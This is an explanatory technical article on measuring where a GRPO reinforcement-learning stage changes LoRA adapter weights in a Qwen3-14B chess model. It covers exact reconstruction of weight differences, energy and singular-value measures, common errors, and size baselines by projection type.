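# Where reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights: LoRA weight differences by layer and projection

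## Background: the weight matrices, LoRA and reinforcement learning

A large language model is, for most purposes, a long series of matrices of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and subtracting the weights saved before a stage of training from those saved after it shows exactly what that stage changed, and where. A change confined to a few matrices is easier to inspect than one spread across the whole network, and a later run might get the same result by training only those matrices. The location of the changes also bears on what reinforcement learning does to a model, which people still argue about.

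Kshirsagar (2026), an independent researcher, made this comparison on a chess-playing model in *The Weight of Silence*. He started from Qwen3-14B, an open-weights model by Alibaba with about 14.8 billion parameters. A stage of reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves on 100 test positions from 48% to 61%, and he measured how much each weight matrix changed during that stage. The preprint covers only one training run per checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

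### The seven matrices of a layer

Qwen3-14B breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through 40 layers, one after another. Between layers, each token is represented by a vector of 5,120 numbers called its hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. Both parts take the hidden state as input and add their output back to it.

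Attention uses four matrices. Three of them, q_proj, k_proj and v_proj, multiply the hidden state to produce a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, describes this average as a weighted mixture of the whole history. The fourth matrix, o_proj, converts the mixture into a vector of 5,120 numbers that the layer can add to the hidden state.

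The model runs this comparison in 40 parallel copies, called heads, each with a query of 128 numbers, for a total query width of 5,120. Qwen3-14B has only eight sets of keys and values, according to the model table in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), and five query heads share each set. Keys and values are therefore narrower, with a width of 8 × 128 = 1,024 each.

The MLP part has three matrices. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes out the formula for a model of the same general type:

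MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

Here x is the hidden state and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Both gate_proj and up_proj expand the 5,120 numbers to 17,408. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is then applied to the gate_proj output. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Suppose one entry of the up_proj output is 2. If the matching gate_proj entry is 5, the product after SiLU is about 9.9, but if it is −5, the product is only about −0.07. A change to gate_proj therefore alters which of the 17,408 entries are nearly zeroed out for a given input, and how much the others are scaled. Finally, down_proj maps the result back to 5,120 numbers.

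The shapes for Qwen3-14B, written as outputs × inputs, are as follows.

| Projection | Input | Output | Shape | Entries (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_proj | hidden state | queries | 5,120 × 5,120 | 26.2 |
| k_proj | hidden state | keys | 1,024 × 5,120 | 5.2 |
| v_proj | hidden state | values | 1,024 × 5,120 | 5.2 |
| o_proj | mixed values | addition to hidden state | 5,120 × 5,120 | 26.2 |
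| gate_proj | hidden state | gate entries | 17,408 × 5,120 | 89.1 |
| up_proj | hidden state | entries to gate | 17,408 × 5,120 | 89.1 |
| down_proj | gated entries | addition to hidden state | 5,120 × 17,408 | 89.1 |

A parameter count confirms the MLP width. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) lists 13,212,482,560 parameters for Qwen3-14B, excluding the vocabulary tables at either end of the model. Forty layers with the shapes above have 13,212,057,600 parameters, and the architecture's small normalization vectors account for exactly the remaining 424,960. Ormerod writes that Qwen models add constants, known as bias terms, to the queries, keys and values, while the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3's developers removed them for this generation. The count supports the report, because no parameters are left over for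 bias terms.

Each of the 40 layers has seven projections, which makes 280 slots. A slot is one projection in one layer, such as down_proj in layer 19. A slot for gate_proj has a matrix with 17 times as many entries as one for k_proj.

### Imitation, then reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate finished answers to prompts by raising the probability that the model assigns to each next token of those answers. Kshirsagar fine-tuned a model this way on 12,002 chess positions, each paired with a written explanation and a best move checked by the chess engine Stockfish. Afterwards the model's answers always followed the required format, but only 38% of its moves were legal, and its answers for 28 of the 100 test positions included a checkmate that wasn't there.

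In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward is checkable when a fixed program can compute it without a human judge or a second model trained to predict human preferences. Kshirsagar's chess setup uses such a reward. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate scores −1, and a correct claim of checkmate scores +1. Any other legal move scores exp(−loss/120), where the loss is how much worse the move is than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. Stockfish's choice therefore scores 1, and a move that gives away half a pawn scores about 0.66.

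GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the developers of the DeepSeekMath model introduced in 2024, turns such rewards into a training signal. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares every answer with the rest of its own group. With rewards r₁ to r_G for a group of G answers, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Kshirsagar used groups of four. Say that for one position the model produces two illegal moves, one legal move that loses half a pawn, and the best move:

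| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal move | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| illegal move | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.99 |
| legal, loses half a pawn | 0.66 | 0.74 | +0.81 |
| best move | 1.00 | 1.09 | +1.18 |

The rewards have a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.92. Training then raises the probability of each token in the last two answers and lowers it for the first two, in proportion to the advantage. The rewards in this group differ much more between legal and illegal moves than between the best move and a decent one. If all four moves had been illegal, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group about which answer to prefer.

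To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO clips the effect of any single update on a token's probability, and a penalty term discourages drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

Subtracting the group mean has a visible effect on the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, compared a series of training methods that moves from SFT to GRPO by adding one ingredient at a time. SFT and GRPO produced differently structured weight changes, and the difference appeared at the step that introduced the subtraction.

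In the chess study, Kshirsagar put a second round of imitation between the first round of SFT and the RL stage. In it he replaced part of the written reasoning with "latent thoughts", positions where the model takes its own last hidden state as its next input instead of a word. He added these two at a time. With four latent thoughts, 48% of the model's moves were legal; with six, 19% were, and he stopped the round there. He started the RL stage from the checkpoint with four, called Stage-2. After 150 steps of GRPO, the resulting checkpoint, Rung-3, made 61% legal moves and no false checkmates on the same 100 chess positions. Agreement with Stockfish's top move stayed at 9–10% throughout, so the RL stage taught the model to follow the rules more often but did not make it a stronger player.

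### LoRA

Training all 13 billion weights in those layers takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing each original matrix W₀ and training two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed constant that sets the scale. Liu and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32, so LoRA doubles the product BA before adding it to W₀. Kshirsagar's adapters also have rank 16, so the adapter for one gate_proj matrix has 360,448 trained numbers instead of 89 million, or 0.4% as many.

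LoRA training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it would without the adapter. An RL stage doesn't have to start this way. Stage-2 already had a trained adapter, so the effect of the chess model's RL stage is the difference between the adapter saved after it and the one saved before it.

At rank 16, A reduces the 5,120 inputs of gate_proj to 16 numbers, and B maps those 16 numbers to 17,408 outputs. The adapter can therefore add only mixtures of the 16 columns of B to the layer's output, and what it adds depends on the input only through those 16 numbers. The rank doesn't limit how large the change can be or how many entries of the matrix it affects. Even a rank-1 change can alter every entry, because a column of nonzero numbers multiplied by a row of nonzero numbers gives a matrix with no zeros.

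### Measuring the size of a change

Write ΔW for the weight difference of a slot, that is, its matrix after the RL stage minus its matrix before. A real ΔW has millions of entries, but a small one shows all the quantities involved:

ΔW = [ 3 0 ; 4 5 ]

with first row (3, 0) and second row (4, 5). The sum of the squared entries is 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50. This sum is the energy of the weight difference. Its square root, about 7.07, is the Frobenius norm, which is simply the ordinary length of a vector applied to a matrix.

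An advantage of energy is that it adds across slots. Two slots with norms 3 and 4 have energies 9 and 16 and a joint energy of 25, so their shares of the total are 36% and 64%. Kshirsagar reports the division between projection types in this way. But squaring exaggerates differences between slots. A slot with twice the norm of another has four times its energy, so percentages of energy look more uneven than the norms.

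The singular values measure how much the same matrix stretches inputs in particular directions. Multiplying the example matrix by the input (1, 1)/√2, which has length 1, gives an output of length √45, about 6.71, and no input of length 1 gives a longer one. The input at right angles to it, (1, −1)/√2, gives an output of length √5, about 2.24. These two lengths are the singular values of the matrix, and the directions of the corresponding inputs and outputs are its singular directions. The squares of a matrix's singular values always add up to its energy, which here is 45 + 5 = 50, as before. The first direction therefore carries 90% of the energy in this weight difference and the second 10%.

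A matrix has as many singular values as the length of its shorter side, so larger matrices usually have more. For a ΔW from LoRA, nearly all of them are zero. A single rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and the difference between two such adapters has at most 32.

### Three ways for a change to be concentrated

A claim that RL changes a model "in a few places" could mean that a few slots hold most of the energy. If the energy were spread evenly over the 280 slots of Qwen3-14B, each would hold 0.36% of it. Energy is concentrated in this sense when it departs from that even spread, for example towards one projection type or the last layers. Differences in matrix size complicate the comparison, because a matrix with 17 times as many entries as another can have more energy even if no single weight in it moved further.

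Another measurement is how the energy of ΔW is spread across directions within one slot. A ΔW may have 32 directions available and still carry nearly all of its energy in one or two. Researchers usually summarize this spread with the effective rank, the number of directions that carry a significant share of the energy.

The claim may instead be that training changed only a small fraction of the individual weights. This is independent of whether the change has few directions. The 2×2 matrix with 5 in both diagonal places and zeros elsewhere has energy 50, split evenly between two directions, and half of its entries are zero. The matrix with about 3.54 in all four places also has energy 50, but all of it is in a single direction and no entry is zero. A LoRA update typically resembles the second matrix, with few directions and almost no zero entries. When someone adds the update to the original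 weights and saves the sum in a common 16-bit format such as bf16, rounding can erase very small changes.

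## Reconstructing the weight difference from saved adapters

Anyone who has the adapters from before and after an RL stage can avoid this rounding by subtracting one from the other directly, without adding either to the base weights. Write s for the scale α/r. Before the RL stage, the full weight matrix of a slot is

W_old = W₀ + s_old B_old A_old

and after it the matrix is

W_new = W₀ + s_new B_new A_new

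W₀ stayed frozen throughout, so it cancels in the subtraction:

ΔW = s_new B_new A_new − s_old B_old A_old

The formula is exact, up to the precision of the saved numbers, because training changed only B and A in the slot. It gives only the net change. If a weight rose during the first half of the stage and fell back by the same amount in the second, its entry in ΔW is zero.

When the RL stage starts with a fresh adapter, B_old is zero and the formula reduces to ΔW = s B A, so the initial random values of A aren't needed. Liu and colleagues started with fresh adapters, so this product at any step of their runs was the total weight change up to that step.

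Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used SFT with LoRA to teach small models a set of made-up facts. They then merged the adapter into the base weights and trained a new one by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. Because the first adapter was already part of the base, the product of the new adapter's matrices gave the weight change from distillation alone. This isn't reinforcement learning with a reward, although the student does learn from its own answers, as in GRPO.

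Kshirsagar needed the longer formula, because Stage-2 already had a trained adapter, and he subtracted two products at each of the 280 slots.

### Why subtracting the factors fails

It's tempting to subtract the old B from the new B and the old A from the new A, and then multiply the two results. A rank-1 example with scale 1 shows what goes wrong. Take

B_old = (1, 0), A_old = (1, 0)

B_new = (1, 1), A_new = (1, 0.5)

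where each B is a column and each A is a row. The two products and their difference are

B_old A_old = [ 1 0 ; 0 0 ]

B_new A_new = [ 1 0.5 ; 1 0.5 ]

ΔW = [ 0 0.5 ; 1 0.5 ]

The energy of the true difference is 0 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. The factor differences are (0, 1) for B and (0, 0.5) for A. Multiplying them gives [ 0 0 ; 0 0.5 ], which has an energy of only 0.25.

Writing the factor differences as ΔB and ΔA shows where the rest went:

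B_new A_new − B_old A_old = ΔB A_old + B_old ΔA + ΔB ΔA

In the example, ΔB A_old supplies the 1 in the lower left corner, B_old ΔA the 0.5 in the upper right, and ΔB ΔA the 0.5 in the lower right. Multiplying the factor differences gives only ΔB ΔA, which is usually by far the smallest of the three terms in a short RL stage. If B and A each change by 1%, the first two terms are each about 1% of the size of the original product, and ΔB ΔA is about 0.01%. Because ΔB ΔA is negligible for very small changes, *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) splits the change in the adapted weight into just two parts, one from B and one from A.

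There is a second problem, which is that many pairs of factors have the same product. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA as it was. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G,

(B G)(G⁻¹ A) = B A

The old adapter in the example could also have been B_old = (2, 0) and A_old = (0.5, 0). The model would compute the same outputs, and ΔW would still have an energy of 1.5. However, the factor differences would now be (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and their product would have an energy of 1 instead of 0.25. This product is not a useful measure of the weight change because it can change even when the model stays the same. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026), which also analyses LoRA adapters, uses only the product BA.

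Subtracting factors works if training keeps one of them fixed. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a LoRA variant called LoRI, in which A keeps its random starting values and training updates only B. If two checkpoints of such an adapter have the same scale s, their weight difference is s (B_new − B_old) A, which has rank at most r.

When both factors change, the difference can have rank up to 2r, because each product has rank at most r and subtracting one from the other can combine the directions of both. The two adapters in the example have rank 1, but their difference has two nonzero singular values. The squares of these values add up to the energy, 1.5, and multiply to the square of the determinant, (−0.5)² = 0.25. The squares are therefore 1.309 and 0.191, so the first direction accounts for 87% of the energy.

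### The exact method

Building every ΔW in full is possible but wasteful. The 280 matrices of Qwen3-14B have 13.2 billion entries in total and would take about 53 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, yet two adapters of only 64 million numbers each determine all of these entries. A singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to find a matrix's singular values and directions, is also slow on a matrix as large as gate_proj.

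Kshirsagar therefore worked with the thin factors throughout. The sizes below are for one gate_proj slot.

1. Put the two B matrices side by side and the two A matrices one above the other: L = [ s_new B_new | −s_old B_old ] and M = [ A_new ; A_old ]. L is 17,408 × 32 and M is 32 × 5,120. Their product L M is ΔW, since the scales and the minus sign are already in L.
2. Apply a QR decomposition to L and to Mᵀ, which is M with rows and columns swapped. This writes each tall matrix as a product, L = Q_L R_L and Mᵀ = Q_M R_M. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each R is a 32 × 32 matrix with zeros below the diagonal.
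3. Multiply the two small matrices to get a 32 × 32 core, K = R_L R_Mᵀ. The full difference is now ΔW = Q_L K Q_Mᵀ.
4. Take the SVD of the core, K = U Σ Vᵀ. The singular values in Σ are those of ΔW. The columns of Q_L U are its output directions, and the columns of Q_M V are its input directions.

The method loses nothing because multiplying a vector by Q_L moves it into a larger space without changing its length. K therefore stretches its inputs by the same amounts as ΔW does. *W2T* (2026) contains a full proof for a single adapter. The proof applies to any product of two thin matrices, so it also covers the stacked case.

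For the small example, the stacks are

L = [ 1 −1 ; 1 0 ] and M = [ 1 0.5 ; 1 0 ]

The QR decompositions give

R_L = [ 1.414 −0.707 ; 0 0.707 ] and R_M = [ 1.118 0.894 ; 0 0.447 ]

and the core is

K = R_L R_Mᵀ = [ 0.949 −0.316 ; 0.632 0.316 ]

The squared entries of K are 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5, as expected. Its determinant is 0.5, so its squared singular values are again 1.309 and 0.191. None of its four entries matches the corresponding entry of ΔW, because K describes the same change in rotated coordinates. Finding which individual weights changed requires multiplying the factors to recover ΔW.

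A 2 × 2 example is too small to show any saving. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) compares the computation needed for a single adapter. Direct SVD grows with d₁d₂², where d₁ is the longer side of the matrix and d₂ the shorter, while the QR route grows with (d₁ + d₂)r² + r³. For a stack of width 32 on gate_proj (r = 32), the expressions give about 460 billion and 23 million. The ratio is roughly 20,000 to 1, though constant factors will change the exact figure.

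### Energy without a decomposition

Many questions about location need only the energy of each slot, and there is an even shorter route to that. The energy of a single product BA is the sum of the entries of

(BᵀB) ⊙ (A Aᵀ)

where both matrices in parentheses are r × r. A similar sum measures the overlap between the old and new products. Write E_new and E_old for the energies of the two products without their scales, and C for the sum of the entries of (B_newᵀ B_old) ⊙ (A_new A_oldᵀ). Then

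energy of ΔW = s_new² E_new + s_old² E_old − 2 s_new s_old C

In the example, E_new = 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, E_old = 1 × 1 = 1 and C = 1 × 1 = 1, so the energy is 2.5 + 1 − 2 = 1.5.

This shortcut is more sensitive to rounding than the SVD because it finds a small number by subtracting large ones. Suppose a slot's old and new products each have an energy near 1, and their difference has a norm of 0.04, which is close to the largest change in the chess study. The difference then has an energy of 0.0016. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, which is precise enough to measure this energy. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so the result would be mostly rounding error. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) uses 32-bit arithmetic for the QR and SVD of single adapters, which is a sensible minimum for differences too.

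Computing the weight difference in higher precision can't recover digits lost when the adapters were saved. With Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, 150 steps at the chess study's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would move a number in A or B by about 0.0003 at most. If that number is around 0.01, adjacent bf16 values are 0.00006 apart, so saving the adapter in bf16 would round off a noticeable part of the RL stage's change.

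### Errors that distort the result

The scale has to come from the adapter's configuration because neither B nor A contains it. Ordinary LoRA sets it to α/r, and a variant called rank-stabilized LoRA sets it to α/√r. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) writes both as α/r^ν, with ν = 1 for ordinary LoRA and ν = 0.5 for the variant. For r = 16 and α = 32, the scale is 2 in ordinary LoRA and 8 in rank-stabilized LoRA, so using the wrong formula makes every norm wrong by a factor of 4 and every energy wrong by a factor of 16.

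A scale error doesn't change the energy shares if it is the same in all slots and both checkpoints, because every slot's energy is multiplied by the same factor. The shares become wrong when the error affects only some layers. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) describes GRPO runs on a 28-layer Qwen model with different ranks in different layers. In each layer α was twice the rank, so the scale was always 2. The uniform baseline had rank 32 and α = 64. Using that α for a layer of rank 8 would give a scale of 8, and the layer would appear to have sixteen times its true energy.

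A scale error in only one of the two checkpoints is even worse, because it can produce a large difference when the adapter hasn't changed. For example, if an unchanged adapter has a true scale of 2 but the analyst reads the new scale as 8, the formula returns 6BA instead of zero.

The two adapters also need the same base model, or W₀ doesn't cancel. A matching model name doesn't guarantee this. Tang and Yang's distilled students, for example, use a base that includes the merged adapter from the first stage. Subtracting that first adapter from a student's adapter would remove a change that the student's adapter doesn't contain. To compare a student with the original Qwen model, one would have to add the first adapter's product to the student's.

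Some software combines several projections, such as q_proj, k_proj and v_proj, into one matrix. An adapter on that matrix has one A shared by all three projections, while B has separate rows for each. In Qwen3-14B, the combined matrix would have 7,168 rows, with 5,120 for the queries and 1,024 each for the keys and values. Multiplying each group of rows of B by the shared A gives the ΔW of each projection. An analyst who treats the whole matrix as q_proj would attribute changes in k_proj and v_proj to q_proj.

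Training can also change parameters that have no adapter. Tang and Yang added new tokens to stand for their made-up facts and trained the vectors for those tokens directly. They report how far these vectors moved separately from the norms of the adapter changes. In other setups, training may also change the normalization vectors or the vocabulary tables, in which case the 280 slots don't account for all of the changes.

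Several LoRA variants need a different formula. *LoRA-Patch* explains that DoRA splits a weight matrix into magnitude and direction, applies the low-rank update to the direction, and learns the magnitude separately. Computing DoRA's ΔW requires the saved magnitudes and the base weights as well as B and A. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes two more variants. GraLoRA divides the matrix into a grid of blocks, each with its own small adapter. RandLoRA adds up several products built from fixed random matrices, so its update isn't limited to rank r.

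Kshirsagar trained his adapters on a copy of Qwen3-14B with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. The difference between the adapters is still exact, because the compression alters W₀ identically before and after the RL stage. The relative change does depend on the choice of W₀, since it is divided by the norm of the original matrix, so anyone who reports it should state which version of W₀ they used.

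A 4-bit base model causes problems when the adapter is merged. Kshirsagar kept the adapter separate when he examined the model's hidden states, because the adapter had learned partly to correct for the 4-bit compression. Merging it into the full-precision weights would have produced a model that never existed during training. If one checkpoint contains the 4-bit weights and the other contains the original weights, their difference includes the compression error of the whole base model as well as the RL change.

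When only merged checkpoints are available, one has to subtract the full matrices, and the result includes any rounding from the merge. Rounding errors aren't confined to the adapter's 32 directions, so the difference may have far more than 32 nonzero singular values.

Computing ΔW x in two ways for a random input x catches many algebra mistakes. The result of s_new B_new (A_new x) − s_old B_old (A_old x), which can be computed without building any large matrix, should equal ΔW x computed from the singular values and directions. In the example, x = (1, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5) − (1, 0) = (0.5, 1.5), and so does ΔW x. This test would not detect a wrong scale, because both calculations would use it. To catch that, one can load both models, feed the same input to the same slot in each, and compare the difference between the slots' outputs with ΔW x.

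### The chess study's checkpoints

Kshirsagar applied the formula to two RL stages. Both derive from the same SFT model, but they start from different checkpoints and train different forms of reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Starts from | Training | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | False checkmates per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen3-14B | imitation, reasoning in words | 38% | 9% | 28 |
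| Rung-1 | SFT | 500 GRPO steps, reasoning in words | 52% | 10% | 0 |
| Stage-2 | SFT | imitation, four latent thoughts | 48% | 10% | 19 |
| Rung-3 | Stage-2 | 150 GRPO steps, four latent thoughts | 61% | 9% | 0 |

The written explanations in the SFT data have five fixed parts, on king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvements. In Stage-2, latent thoughts replace the first two. The main weight difference is Rung-3 minus Stage-2. The comparison difference, Rung-1 minus SFT, involves no latent reasoning.

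The two RL stages used the same reward, group size and drift penalty strength. Rung-1 used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The latent model lost its ability to play legal moves at that rate, so Kshirsagar lowered it to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for Rung-3. He used a frozen copy of Stage-2 as Rung-3's reference because the raw Qwen model would have pulled the policy away from what it had learned in the latent stage. Rung-1 differs from Rung-3 in starting point, reasoning format, learning rate and number of steps. It is a useful second case, but it can't show how much Rung-3 would vary with a different random seed.

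Kshirsagar gives no weight difference for a third RL run, which might have been a closer comparison. That run also started from Stage-2 and lasted 150 steps, but it chose each latent thought by sampling a token so that the reward could influence the thoughts directly. Switching to sampled thoughts lowered the share of legal moves from 48% to 44% before training began, and the run ended with 50% legal moves and 15 false checkmates.

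During the RL stage from Stage-2 to Rung-3, the share of legal moves reached 56% at step 100, 60% at step 125 and 61% at step 150. False claims of checkmate fell from 19 to 2 by step 100 and to 0 by step 125. Agreement with Stockfish stayed at 9–10%, and a random legal move would match Stockfish's choice nearly 10% of the time. On the 42 positions where both Stage-2 and Rung-3 played legally, the median difference in move quality was zero, and the average favoured Stage-2 by about a fifth of a pawn.

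Kshirsagar looked at the weights because of an experiment on the latent thoughts. When he replaced all four thoughts with one fixed average vector, the share of legal moves stayed at 48% for Stage-2 and 58% for Rung-3. Random vectors of the same length also made almost no difference, but vectors of exact zeros reduced the share to 1% for Stage-2 and 9% for Rung-3. He concluded that the gain lies in the weights and not in what the model computes in its thoughts. Any gain from this training must lie in the weights, since training changed nothing else, but the experiment does make it unlikely that the new weights help by producing thoughts with more information about the position.

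The unaltered Rung-3 scored 58% in that experiment and 61% in the main test, with the same adapter on the same 100 positions. Kshirsagar attributes the gap to small variations in how the hardware unpacks 4-bit weights. On 1,000 positions, 56.7% of Rung-3's moves were legal, and it falsely claimed checkmate five times. He didn't run Stage-2 on the larger set.

With 100 positions per checkpoint, the improvement from 48% to 61% has a standard error of about 7 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples, so the true gain could plausibly be as small as a few points or as large as twenty or more. The drop from 19 false checkmates to none is much harder to explain by chance. This uncertainty doesn't affect the weight differences, which don't depend on the test positions.

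Kshirsagar's figure of 86% of the energy in the MLP matrices is exact, but it has no margin of error because each weight difference comes from only one run. He limits his claims to LoRA training of one 14-billion-parameter model on chess.

ΔW also does not separate what the model learned from drift that any training would cause. Tang and Yang controlled for this by training some students to match an exact copy of their own starting point, which left them nothing to learn. In the Qwen3-4B runs, the weights of such a student still moved by a norm of 0.32, compared with 1.27 for a student that learned to evaluate branching calculations with the same training method. The control's change therefore had about 6% of the energy (squared norm) of the other student's. The chess study has no such control. A GRPO run from Stage-2 with random rewards would show whether drift alone favours the same matrices.

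## How the change divides between MLP and attention projections

Kshirsagar added up the energy of the weight change in the RL stage, from Stage-2 to Rung-3, by projection type. The three MLP projections had 86.2% of the total, including 56.5% in gate_proj alone, and the four attention projections had 13.8%. Kshirsagar describes the change as concentrated, but the MLP matrices also contain most of the weights, so they would have most of the energy even if training changed all weights by similar amounts.

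A size baseline is the share of energy a projection would have if only matrix dimensions determined it. Kshirsagar doesn't compare his shares with one, so the baselines below are calculated for this report from the shapes of Qwen3-14B's matrices. The two sensible ways to calculate them give different baselines for down_proj.

### Comparison with the number of weights

The simplest baseline assumes that a typical weight moves equally far in every matrix, so each projection's share of the energy equals its share of the weights. This assumption is natural when Adam updates all the weights directly, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far per step as weights with large ones.

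| Projection | Energy share | Share of the weights | Energy ÷ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | 56.5% | 27.0% | 2.1 |
| up_proj | 18.7% | 27.0% | 0.7 |
| down_proj | 10.9% | 27.0% | 0.4 |
| q_proj | 7.6% | 7.9% | 1.0 |
| o_proj | 4.1% | 7.9% | 0.5 |
| k_proj | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| v_proj | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| MLP total | 86.2% | 81.0% | 1.1 |
| Attention total | 13.8% | 19.0% | 0.7 |

The MLP has 86.2% of the weight change's energy, only about five points more than its share of the weights, so most of the apparent concentration in the MLP is due to its size. The energy is split much more unevenly within the MLP. Its three matrices each have 89.1 million entries, yet gate_proj has three times the energy of up_proj and five times that of down_proj.

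### Comparison with output width

LoRA doesn't update the weights directly, so it needs a different baseline. A new adapter starts with B at zero and A at random values. Hugging Face's popular PEFT library draws the entries of A uniformly between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in, where d_in is the number of inputs. The average squared entry is 1/(3 d_in). Each row of A has d_in entries, so its squared length is about 1/3 regardless of the number of inputs.

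Suppose that Adam moves every entry of B by about the same amount b, and that A barely changes. A column of B has one entry per output, so its squared length is d_out b². The rows of A are random vectors with thousands of entries, which makes them nearly perpendicular to one another, so the energies of the r column-row products simply add up:

energy ≈ s² × r × (d_out b²) × 1/3

Here s is again the scale α/r. Because s, the rank and b are the same for every projection, and the expected energy doesn't depend on d_in, it is proportional to the number of outputs. In Qwen3-14B this matters most for down_proj, which has as many weights as gate_proj but 5,120 outputs instead of 17,408.

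The cancellation depends on how A is initialized. If its entries had the same typical size in every matrix, a row with more inputs would have a larger norm. The energy would then be proportional to the number of weights, d_out × d_in, so the first baseline would apply to LoRA as well.

With the usual initialization, the expected shares are as follows.

| Projection | Outputs | Expected share | Measured share | Measured ÷ expected |
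|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | 17,408 | 33.3% | 56.5% | 1.7 |
| up_proj | 17,408 | 33.3% | 18.7% | 0.6 |
| down_proj | 5,120 | 9.8% | 10.9% | 1.1 |
| q_proj | 5,120 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| o_proj | 5,120 | 9.8% | 4.1% | 0.4 |
| k_proj | 1,024 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7 |
| v_proj | 1,024 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The change in down_proj is far smaller than expected from its number of weights, but about as large as expected from its output width. Under the width baseline, the excess in gate_proj is smaller but still large, and the MLP's expected share of the change falls from 81% to 76%.

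### An adapter that already had training

The width baseline assumes a fresh adapter, but the chess model's RL stage started from Stage-2, whose adapter had already been through imitation training. Its B was no longer zero, so moving A also changed the weights. For a short RL stage with the same scale before and after,

ΔW ≈ s (ΔB A_old + B_old ΔA)

The energy of ΔB A_old follows the derivation above as long as the rows of A_old have kept roughly their original length. If Adam moves every entry of A by about the same amount, the energy of B_old ΔA is instead proportional to d_out × d_in, as in the weight-count baseline. This is because rows of ΔA with more inputs are longer, and no other factor cancels the extra length.

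Whether B_old ΔA or ΔB A_old matters more depends on how large the entries of B_old and A_old are. If the entries of B_old are typically a tenth as large as those of A_old, then B_old ΔA has about 1% of the energy of ΔB A_old, and the width baseline is still a good guide. If they are equally large, the two parts have equal energy. Kshirsagar doesn't report these sizes for Stage-2. Training can also align the columns of B or the rows of A with one another, which neither baseline accounts for.

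A reasonable expectation for the chess adapter is therefore between the two baselines: 27–33% each for gate_proj and up_proj, 10–27% for down_proj, 8–10% each for q_proj and o_proj, and 1.6–2.0% each for k_proj and v_proj. The measured share is well above this range for gate_proj (56.5%) and well below it for up_proj (18.7%). The shares for o_proj and v_proj are only about half of what either baseline predicts.

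In the chess run, the MLP's share of the energy is above the expected range of 76–81%, but gate_proj accounts for all of the excess. Among the other six projections, up_proj and down_proj have 68% of the energy, which is between the 65% expected from output width and the 74% expected from the number of weights.

The excess also comes from many layers rather than one unusual layer. Nine of the ten slots with the largest norms are gate_proj matrices, in layers ranging from 1 to 38. The other is down_proj in layer 19, which has the largest norm.

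### Checking the width baseline on other adapters

The width baseline should work best on fresh adapters. Two studies report norms by projection for such adapters. Neither study trained the adapters it measured using reinforcement learning with a reward, but the results can still show how ordinary LoRA training changes matrices of different shapes.

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained a separate adapter for each of 50 invented users to make the model remember facts about that user. Each adapter covered only the four attention projections and was trained by supervised learning on about 12 questions and answers. Deng then averaged the Frobenius norms over layers and users.

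In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, q_proj and o_proj have 4,096 outputs each, while k_proj and v_proj have 1,024 each. If the energy of the weight change is proportional to output width, its norm is proportional to the square root of that width, so the norms for q_proj and o_proj should be √(4096/1024) = 2 times those for k_proj and v_proj. Deng measured norms of 0.654 for q_proj and 0.657 for o_proj, against 0.328 for k_proj and 0.341 for v_proj, which gives ratios between 1.9 and 2.0.

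The agreement is good, but it doesn't distinguish between the baselines, because the number of weights predicts the same ratio. All four matrices in this model have 4,096 inputs, so q_proj and o_proj also have four times as many weights as k_proj and v_proj.

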